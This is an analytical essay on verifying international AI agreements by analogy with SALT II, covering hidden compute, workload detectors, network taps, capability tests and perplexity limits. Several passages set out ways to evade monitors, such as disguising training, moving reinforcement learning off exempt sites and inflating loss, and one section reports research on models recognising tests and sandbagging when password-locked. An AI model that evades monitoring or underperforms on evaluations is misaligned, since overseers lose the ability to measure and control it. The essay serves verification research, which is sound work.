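On the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending partly on the numbers involved. An honest operator might have used any amount in that range, so a monitor cannot object to energy use near the top of it, which leaves room for hidden work. An 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. In theory, the hidden work could equal up to 1.16 times the chip's maximum 16-bit output. (The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.) The most the researchers hid in practice was 0.41 times that output.

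The ceiling falls to 0.34 if monitors re-run the declared work on their own chips and know how fast the operator's chips ran. It falls to 0.059 with further assumptions about the hidden work and idle power. Kimpson and colleagues add that no method of observing chip speed is ready for use, and that re-running the work hardly helps without one.

Even a fraction of 0.059 is a lot of computing at a large site. If it applied to 10,000 H100s, the operator could hide as much computing as 590 chips do at full speed. In about 20 days, that would add up to 10^24 FLOP, the amount at which the draft treaty in the previous section bans training.

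### Limits on the network

Inspectors can count cables and switches and measure how much data they carry. The draft treaty limits links between separate clusters to 25 gigabits a second. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and copying it over such a link would take 64 seconds. Ordinary training exchanges a similar amount of data at every step, so steps that normally take about a second would take more than a minute.

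This is the closest data-centre equivalent of a bomber without a bomb bay. Inspectors can see the layout of the network without learning anything about the models or customers, and they need no new technology. But they would have to return repeatedly, because technicians can add cables quickly.

A bigger problem is that developers are looking for ways to train with less communication. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes the worst case, in which developers can train large models across several distant sites with almost no loss of efficiency. If this happens, a missing network will no longer be evidence that a building can't be used for such training, even though the building itself has not changed. SALT II had no equivalent problem, since no new flying technique would let a bomber launch missiles it had no way to carry.

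### Restricted and sealed chips

A manufacturer could instead make chips that are poor at training. Kimpson and colleagues do not consider 8-bit integer arithmetic a viable way to train a leading model from scratch, although finished models can run on it. A chip limited to that arithmetic would therefore have a functional difference, at least until someone found a better way to train with it. Inspectors would need to confirm that the circuits for other formats were missing, not just switched off. The rule could cover only new chips, since the A100 and its successors handle both 8-bit integers and the formats used for training.

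Sealed chips would restrict or record the software that runs on them. A chip can already produce a signed statement of its identity and security updates, a process known as attestation. It can also run a program in a protected area and let an outsider confirm which program it is, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this approach for AI treaties. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run.

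In principle, a rival would learn only what the agreement allowed the chip to disclose. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but they list unsolved technical problems and the risk of untrustworthy suppliers, and say that insecure chips might need replacing. The supplier problem is especially awkward between the United States and China, because officials in each country would have to trust reports from chips designed in the other. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises each government to distrust any chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it.

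### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a chip is doing from physical signs such as power use, without reading its data. Three experiments in 2026 tested how well this works, including when operators try to disguise training.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They ran five rounds in which one side invented disguises and the other retrained the detector. But the operator's own software supplies the readings, so they could be false. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. The update at the end of each training step produces an electrical pattern that inference does not.

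In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured an H200's current, but trained the detector only on the declared work, to flag anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had proposed this approach, in which an operator shows that a chip's activity matches an approved signature, such as that of inference with a particular model on a particular cluster.

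| Test | Material | Overall result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy on undisguised work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Not tested |

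The disguises in the last column were new to the detectors. Most other disguises were much less effective. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught three of their four disguises at least 99% of the time, and the four slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because large training runs need thousands of chips. Kimpson's detector found all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

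Kimpson's approach is attractive because inspectors do not have to foresee every disguise, but it depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. Inspectors will notice if they leave out some permitted work, because the detector will raise constant alarms. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may come to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. Inspectors who compare warheads with a reference warhead have a similar problem, since they first have to know that the reference is genuine. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works.

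An alarm from this detector indicates that the chip is doing undeclared work, but not that the work is AI training. The detector went off almost continuously when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

The number of investigations could become unmanageable. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. Inspectors could require several chips to raise the alarm together before investigating, but nobody has tested the method at that scale. Kimpson's test model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

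These sensors do not read a model or its data directly, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design of AI models and even users' text. A slower sensor would presumably reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Physical signals can show that a chip is probably running inference, but not which model it is running or for whom. To check that, inspectors could repeat some of the work and see whether they get the same answers.

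Cankaya describes how rival governments might do this without handing over secrets. Devices called network taps would copy the data moving through a data centre and calculate a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. The inspectors would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would send the matching data into a sealed room on the site, where computers supplied by both sides would repeat the work and release only an agreed verdict. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a simpler tap at the point where the data centre connects to the outside world.

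Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share p of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance that n random samples all miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.8% of that. If samples were chosen in proportion to the computation involved, about 380 would give a 95% chance of including part of the run. Sampling part of a 10^22 FLOP run with the same probability would take about 38,000 samples.

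The calculation covers only recorded work. An operator who bypassed the taps could run as many forbidden jobs as the spare chips allowed, and the samples would all pass. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining re-running with power meters, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site must have done. The A100 measurements show that this comparison is still very imprecise.

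Cankaya relies on deterrence to cover what remains. A government that wants to cheat has to avoid every check every time, and it will hold back if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. That works only if the penalty is large, and SALT II had no procedure for imposing one. An operator could also blame a mismatch on a faulty chip, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

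The sealed room has not yet been tested between two hostile governments. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps inside a data centre would add 0.2% to 1.5% to its total cost upfront, and says the basic parts are already on sale. Security and integration with existing equipment are unresolved.

### Inspectors and auditors

All these methods except satellite images require people to visit the site. Someone has to install the sensors and confirm that no cable bypasses them and that nobody has replaced them since the last visit. Cankaya would have monitors track everyone who enters the data centre and every device they touch.

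Governments have long experience with this kind of access from nuclear inspections. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods could carry over to AI. Fujimoto and Benz doubt the comparison because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, and AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Their objection has less force here because inspectors at an exempt site would be checking whether the chips were training a model, and cables and electrical current are physical evidence of that.

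Visits also reveal the most. Even an inspector who never sees a screen can learn how many chips the site has, how the operator connects and cools them, and who works there.

American AI companies are about to admit a different kind of outsider. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors to "monitor model safety", according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The dates for control standards and board reviews are in January.

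The accord is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors, so the auditors' access will presumably depend on their contracts. To monitor model safety, an auditor needs test results, internal procedures and perhaps the models themselves. Checking that a data centre never trains a model would require workload records or sensors as well. A foreign government would have little reason to trust an auditor chosen and paid by the company. The accord may still give companies useful practice in letting outsiders examine their secrets.

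### An inference site converted to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, such as programming problems, and a program scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference's share of the work depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. Suppose the model produces n words of practice for each word used to adjust it. Training on a word takes about three times as much computation as producing it, so inference accounts for n ÷ (n + 3) of the operations. That is 25% if the developer uses every attempt once, and 75% if it discards eight out of nine. Inference takes a larger share of chip time, because chips producing text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they ran at a tenth of the speed they reach in training, inference would take up 77% of the time even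 with no attempts discarded.

A treaty might exempt a site of 10,000 chips because it only serves customers, and two years later its operator might start using it for reinforcement learning. The operator could update the model at the same site. Or the exempt site could generate the model's attempts at tasks and send them to a second data centre, which would update the model and send it back. The "inference only" label would then still be literally true, because no chip at the exempt site would do any training.

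| Rule for the exempt site | Adjustments made on site | Adjustments made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Declared label | Misses it | Misses it |
| Satellite images | Miss it | Miss it |
| Power meter for the whole site | Uncertain | Probably misses it |
| No fast links between machines | Slows a large model's adjustments | Has little effect |
| Current sensor on every chip | Probably catches it | Probably misses it |
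| Registered models only, with samples re-run | Should catch it | Should catch it |
| No exemption | Already counted | Already counted |

The power meter might miss even the version with adjustments on site, because long stretches of practice would interrupt the regular rhythm of training. This is a guess, since the experiments concentrated on more conventional training. The network limit fails in the split version because the returned model takes only about a minute to arrive over a 25-gigabit link. With one transfer an hour, the site would lose less than 2% of its time.

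Current sensors would probably detect the adjustments, but practice looks too much like ordinary service for them to tell the two apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a model answering questions about sport would produce much the same chip activity as one answering questions about cybersecurity. A model solving practice problems would presumably be just as hard to distinguish from one helping a customer with the same kind of problem.

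A rule limiting which models a site may run is the most likely to catch the conversion. If the operator may run only models whose hashes are on a register, any adjustment produces an unregistered model, and inspectors who re-ran samples with the registered version would get different answers. Cankaya suggests rules of this kind, under which developers would report models during training and get approval before using them. Reinforcement learning would be hard to hide under such a rule because it keeps producing new versions. An agreement could count the site once a changed model arrived, much as SALT II counted a converted bomber once it left the shop.

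The rule would still miss an operator who used a registered model to generate many attempts and trained another model on them elsewhere. To catch that, inspectors would need to know what the requests were for, so they would have to look at customers' data or trust a program in the sealed room to judge. An agreement should also say whether practice counts toward the size of a training run. If only the adjustments count, a developer could do most of the computing at exempt sites without bringing the run closer to its limit. Cankaya lists hidden inference and reinforcement learning among the open questions. Until the re-running system exists, the only dependable way to cover such a site is to keep it in the count.

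### How much openness rivals can accept

The methods that would catch the conversion also expose the most information. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general theory of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough openness to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens either side's security. If showing compliance requires more openness than both sides can tolerate, they will keep arming even though a deal would save them money. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in the Cold War, the arms competition between the world wars and the disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991.

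Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to dual-use technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They developed the two scales that Hickey applied to AI, distinguishability and integration, and argued that agreements are hardest when civilian and military uses are both hard to tell apart and deeply intertwined.

AI data centres fit the theory fairly well. Governments might accept power meters because they reveal little, but the meters cannot rule out a large amount of hidden work. Re-running samples could verify much more, but the operator would have to bring its models and customers' data into a room that a rival helped to build. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the "central political challenge" for some AI agreements. They judge that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.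 Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make such rules credible without exposing secrets.

If the sealed room works, computers could examine everything while the rival government learned only the verdict. Coe and Vaynman's theory would still hold, but verification would require less openness. However, a single flaw could expose a leading model to a rival's intelligence service, whereas a Soviet inspector who saw too much of a B-52 could not take home a working copy.

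Keeping civilian and military computing at separate sites would help as well. START I required separate bases for conventional bombers, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. If a company served ordinary customers from one data centre and the armed forces from another, it could open the civilian centre to inspectors without revealing anything about the military one, though the models at the civilian centre would still be valuable secrets.

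An exemption would also be optional. A government that did not want inspectors in a data centre could leave it in the count and accept a smaller allowance for its other sites. Governments would probably keep military sites closed. This works if the treaty limits the total number of chips or data centres, as SALT II limited bombers, but not if it limits the size of training runs, because counting a closed site would not show what its operator had trained there.

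## Counting AI models by tested capability

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so an agreement might limit capability directly. SALT II's 600-kilometre rule is a possible precedent. It covered any cruise missile that had flown farther than that in a test, and any other that could. Showing a capability in a test could settle an AI model's status just as firmly, but a failed test would be much weaker evidence, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried and some models can recognise a test. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text, which is simpler to measure but doesn't capture much of the recent progress in AI.

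### Tested or capable?

An AI agreement would need both parts of the 600-kilometre rule, the test record and the words "capable of". If only test results counted, a developer could avoid the limit by not running the test. But if the agreement didn't refer to test results, two governments could argue indefinitely about what a model was capable of.

The comparison fails because a foreign government cannot observe AI tests on its own. American radars and listening stations tracked Soviet missile tests without Soviet help, but a capability evaluation takes place inside a data centre, and a foreign government learns the result only if the testers publish it or let observers in. An AI agreement would also have to require tests and settle who runs them, whereas SALT II did not have to require tests because no air force would rely on a missile it had never flown.

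Adding up models as SALT II added up bombers also makes little sense, because a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and the number of copies running depends on the chips available. "Counting" a model would therefore mean placing it in a restricted class, with rules on who may train, run or release it.

### Anthropic's threshold for expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

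Anthropic's standard goes further than SALT II because it can apply on the basis of models that nobody has finished, whereas a missile "capable of" 600 kilometres already existed. This allows precautions to begin before a dangerous model exists. A company can use such a standard because it judges itself with its own data. But rival governments could each claim to expect a breakthrough in the other's laboratories, and neither could disprove the claim.

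Even observed progress is hard for outsiders to check. In November 2026, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help others speed up their progress too.

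A treaty could make expectations less arbitrary by fixing the forecasting method in advance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six methods by backtesting, which means predicting results that are already known. Some methods predict a model's test score directly from its training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability and then calculate the score from that. With an agreed formula, a model whose predicted score crossed the threshold could count until a test showed otherwise. But a warning would matter most when someone invents a new way to train models, and a formula fitted to past models could fail then.

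### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network they had been asked to break into. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than an earlier one that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

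Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9 reasonably concludes that the test does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. But the National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the network's design, said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest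 cyber test in five hours*).

Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a treaty, because a government that controls a model can remove them. The other two test conditions are harder to deal with. Both Astra models would count under a threshold worded as "can break into a hardened network without human help". If the wording said "defended network", it would be unclear whether they counted, and a government that wanted its model exempt would certainly cite the setup error. Negotiators would have to specify the test conditions in detail and allow a repeat when something went wrong. They did not need such provisions to apply the 600-kilometre rule to a missile that had flown 1,000 kilometres.

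### What a failed test leaves open

The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are weaker evidence than the successes of its successors. Suppose a model fails 12 times out of 12. If its real chance of success in each run is s, the probability of that result is:

(1 − s)^12

The probability of twelve straight failures stays above 5% until the success rate s reaches about 22%. Twelve failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in five. An attacker who ran such a model ten times would have about an 89% chance of getting in at least once, and the ten runs would cost $1,680 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run.

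The calculation assumes that every run uses the same method, but an attacker can also change the method. Under SALT II, a missile in its "standard design mode" could fly only until its fuel ran out. A model has no such limit, because its user can let it work for longer, give it better software tools, run several copies together or rewrite the instructions, and each change may turn a failure into a success. The closest equivalent to fuel is the money spent on inference, and the user decides how much to spend.

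An agreement could define a standard design mode for models, with safeguards off, a listed set of tools, and 20 attempts at no more than $10,000 each. Two teams of testers would then probably get similar results. But the limit would be artificial, since a government could spend a thousand times as much on a real attack. As computing became cheaper, $10,000 would also buy more work each year, so it would be better to state the budget in FLOP.

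Testers also need enough access to the model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the British institute seems to have tested it with the safeguards in place. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, argued that testers with such limited access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and newer techniques. Google DeepMind had at least let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The Zero Energy test was run with safeguards disabled, so it did not have this problem.

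### Tests that wear out

An AI test becomes outdated quickly, unlike a limit on distance. MMLU, for example, is a set of exam questions published in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A treaty threshold of 90% would have covered no models for years, and then nearly every leading one.

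*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the Zero Energy test and that the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it on their first try. It can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, though it can no longer show how far ahead the strongest are.

Researchers can get round this by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold efficiency estimate, links easy and hard tests through the models that have taken both. On its scale, the best models improved each year by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Such a scale can keep measuring progress after models score too high on any single test for it to be useful. It ranks models, but a score is harder to interpret than a missile's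 range in kilometres. Nobody knows in advance which score corresponds to, say, the ability to design a pathogen, and a small increase in score might bring a large increase in danger.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which a cruise missile could not do. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Those models are now old, and newer ones are presumably better at this.

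A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it, but a developer can train it to do so. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The models also underperformed on a test of hazardous knowledge that was not used in the training. A government could give inspectors a model locked in this way, withhold the password, and cite the poor results as proof of compliance.

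Further training is a fairly good way to reveal a hidden skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) found that a little training on a few good demonstrations of the skill was often enough to bring it back. When there were no demonstrations but the model's answers could be scored, reinforcement learning often worked too. Inspectors who could retrain a model would therefore be much harder to fool than inspectors who could only question it. But they would need access to its weights, which a developer would be very reluctant to give a rival government. The sealed room proposed for re-running declared work might help, if it can be made secure.

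Inspectors might one day look for the ability inside the model instead of testing its behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz judge that this research, known as mechanistic interpretability, cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Inspectors therefore still have to rely on retraining and repeated tests, which may not find everything.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

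In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers share perplexity as a measure, which does not depend on how hard testers try. Jakub Pachocki (2026), its chief scientist, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. He suggested common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

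Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the wider case in *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for continued work on smarter AI, but also for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

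SALT II set its limits for a fixed term, while OpenAI's would rise whenever safety research caught up. Someone would have to decide when that had happened, and every developer would have a commercial interest in the decision. Developers may not even agree on a starting point. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on how.

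### How perplexity works

In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by text it has not seen. At each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, averages the surprise over the words that actually came:

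log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct word)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four words and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The values of −ln are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04, so the perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

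Pachocki's figures lie in the same range. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91; a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.68 and 0.70.

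The measure has several advantages for an agreement. Prompts, tools and later safeguards do not affect it. Developers can track it during training, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so it could be the basis for an "expected" standard. It also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on FLOP does not.

Perplexity does not measure ability relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. The figures match abilities to log-perplexities only in retrospect. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself names four problems: the gap between perplexity and practical evaluations, the difficulty of comparing developers, progress made outside pretraining, and the unknown lowest value that perplexity can reach.

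### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

His main one is that pretraining loss cannot measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives his figures for four OpenAI models on a combined capability score that Anthropic calculates internally.

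| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal. The longer record is even stronger evidence against the proposal. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of the company's progress up to late 2025.

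Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this gap using 19 openly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. It fits an equation that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rate of improvement would have been 52% as high if perplexity had stayed fixed. The uncertainty is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Under an actual cap, companies would also move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, which could raise the figure.

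Kaplan also objects to that shift because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Capping the safer part of training might therefore encourage more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also argues that developers could raise a model's loss on purpose without weakening it, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler version would work nearly as well. If a model at 0.76 gave one word in a hundred a probability of one in a million where it would normally have given 1/2, its log-perplexity would rise by:

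0.01 × (ln 1,000,000 − ln 2) = 0.13

That would take it to 0.89, close to GPT-4.

### The replies

Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, had considered most of these points two days before Kaplan wrote. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain the model briefly to recover anything hidden. They expect auditors to notice crude tricks but are less sure about honest changes of method. For example, if a company starts training its models to predict several words at once instead of only the next one, their perplexity may get worse for reasons unrelated to the limit.

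Larsen and colleagues are less worried about comparing developers. Faisal (2026) says in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. But Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of texts. Ivanov's work supports them, at least for open models. After he corrected for differences in how models divide up text, it made little difference whether he measured perplexity on web pages, code or a mixture.

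They partly agree with Kaplan about reinforcement learning. Existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something stronger despite the cap. They take this as a reason to keep the cap and add other limits. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" allows for such limits.

Larsen and colleagues' larger worry is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap stopped companies from using them. These methods could leak or be stolen, and a company that broke the limit might catch up with the old trend very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, but they would accept a perplexity limit alone if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

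Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss, the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures are harder to game and cover more of the danger, but they bring back the testing difficulties that perplexity was meant to avoid. American companies in a voluntary pact could probably tolerate those difficulties. For a treaty between rivals, a crude measure that auditors can recalculate may be more useful than a better one that depends on the developer's cooperation, provided that nobody mistakes the crude measure for a complete limit.

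### Which models belong to the same type?

Under SALT II's type rule, if one missile could fly more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type counted. The rule suits exact copies of an AI model, which have the same abilities. It is harder to apply to a model's descendants, because developers routinely turn one model into many others.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further, for instance on legal documents. The new model starts with nearly all of the original's abilities, so it should keep the original's classification. An owner who believes that the model has lost the ability that led to that classification should have to prove it, as the owner of a shorter-range missile had to make it look different from longer-range ones. The work on password-locked models suggests requiring strong proof, because an ability that seems to have disappeared may return after training on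 a few examples.

If a modified version of a model crosses a capability threshold, it would be sensible to reclassify the original only if a small amount of extra training was enough to cross it. Under SALT II, a single long flight reclassified missiles already in the depots, which was fair because the same factory had built them to the same design. If the same rule applied to AI and a skilled team spent months improving a published model until it crossed a threshold, the original and every other version would be reclassified, including those held by people who had never heard of the team.

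Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, is a harder case. The two models may share no weights and differ in size and design, and the new one may gain much of the stronger one's ability or very little. A rule that any distilled model inherits the stronger model's status would cover almost every new model, because almost all of them learn from some of the AI-written text on the internet. A better rule might presume that a model has inherited the ability if its developer deliberately trained it on a restricted model's answers, but allow a test to overturn that presumption.

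### Tracing a model's descent

A hash of a model's weights identifies an exact copy, but changing just one of the billions of weights produces a different hash. A hash is therefore easy to check but unrelated to what the model can do, like a marking painted on a bomber.

Comparing the models' weights works much better. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models had started from separate random numbers or shared an ancestor. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair, even after long fine-tuning. A second test compares the models' internal activity and was designed to resist deliberate disguise. Both tests need both models' weights, so they are easy to use on published models but would need a secure arrangement for secret ones.

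Distillation leaves fainter traces. If the teacher's answers carry a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers do not notice, a student trained on them may pick up the pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports detecting the pattern with high confidence in an open model when only 5% of its training text came from a watermarked teacher. The method works only if the teacher's answers are watermarked, and a student's developer could try to remove the pattern by rewording them. It can also flag models that learned little of importance, because a trace shows that a student was trained on the teacher's answers, not that it can do what the teacher can. Records of unusually large numbers of requests to the teacher would be useful supporting evidence.

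| Descendant | Suggested status | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same as the parent | Hash of the weights |
| Fine-tuned model | Same, unless a demanding test shows otherwise | Comparison of weights |
| Distilled model | Presumed the same if the training was deliberate | Watermark traces and request records |

### Models that anyone can download

A national total stops being meaningful for models whose weights have been published, because every government can obtain them and no one can recall the copies. A treaty could still control publication itself. SALT II counted a converted bomber when it left the shop, and the corresponding moment for a model is just before publication, when its developer can still withhold it.

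A test at that moment would have to allow for what other people will do later, when they remove the model's safeguards, fine-tune it and find better ways to use it. The testers should try these things first and leave a margin for methods not yet invented. Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of how large that margin should be. If outsiders could improve a published model by 6.9 points a year, a model that had to stay below a threshold for two years would need to start about 14 points under it. The estimate comes from professional developers releasing new models, so most users would probably achieve smaller gains, but a government with its own laboratories might achieve at least as much.
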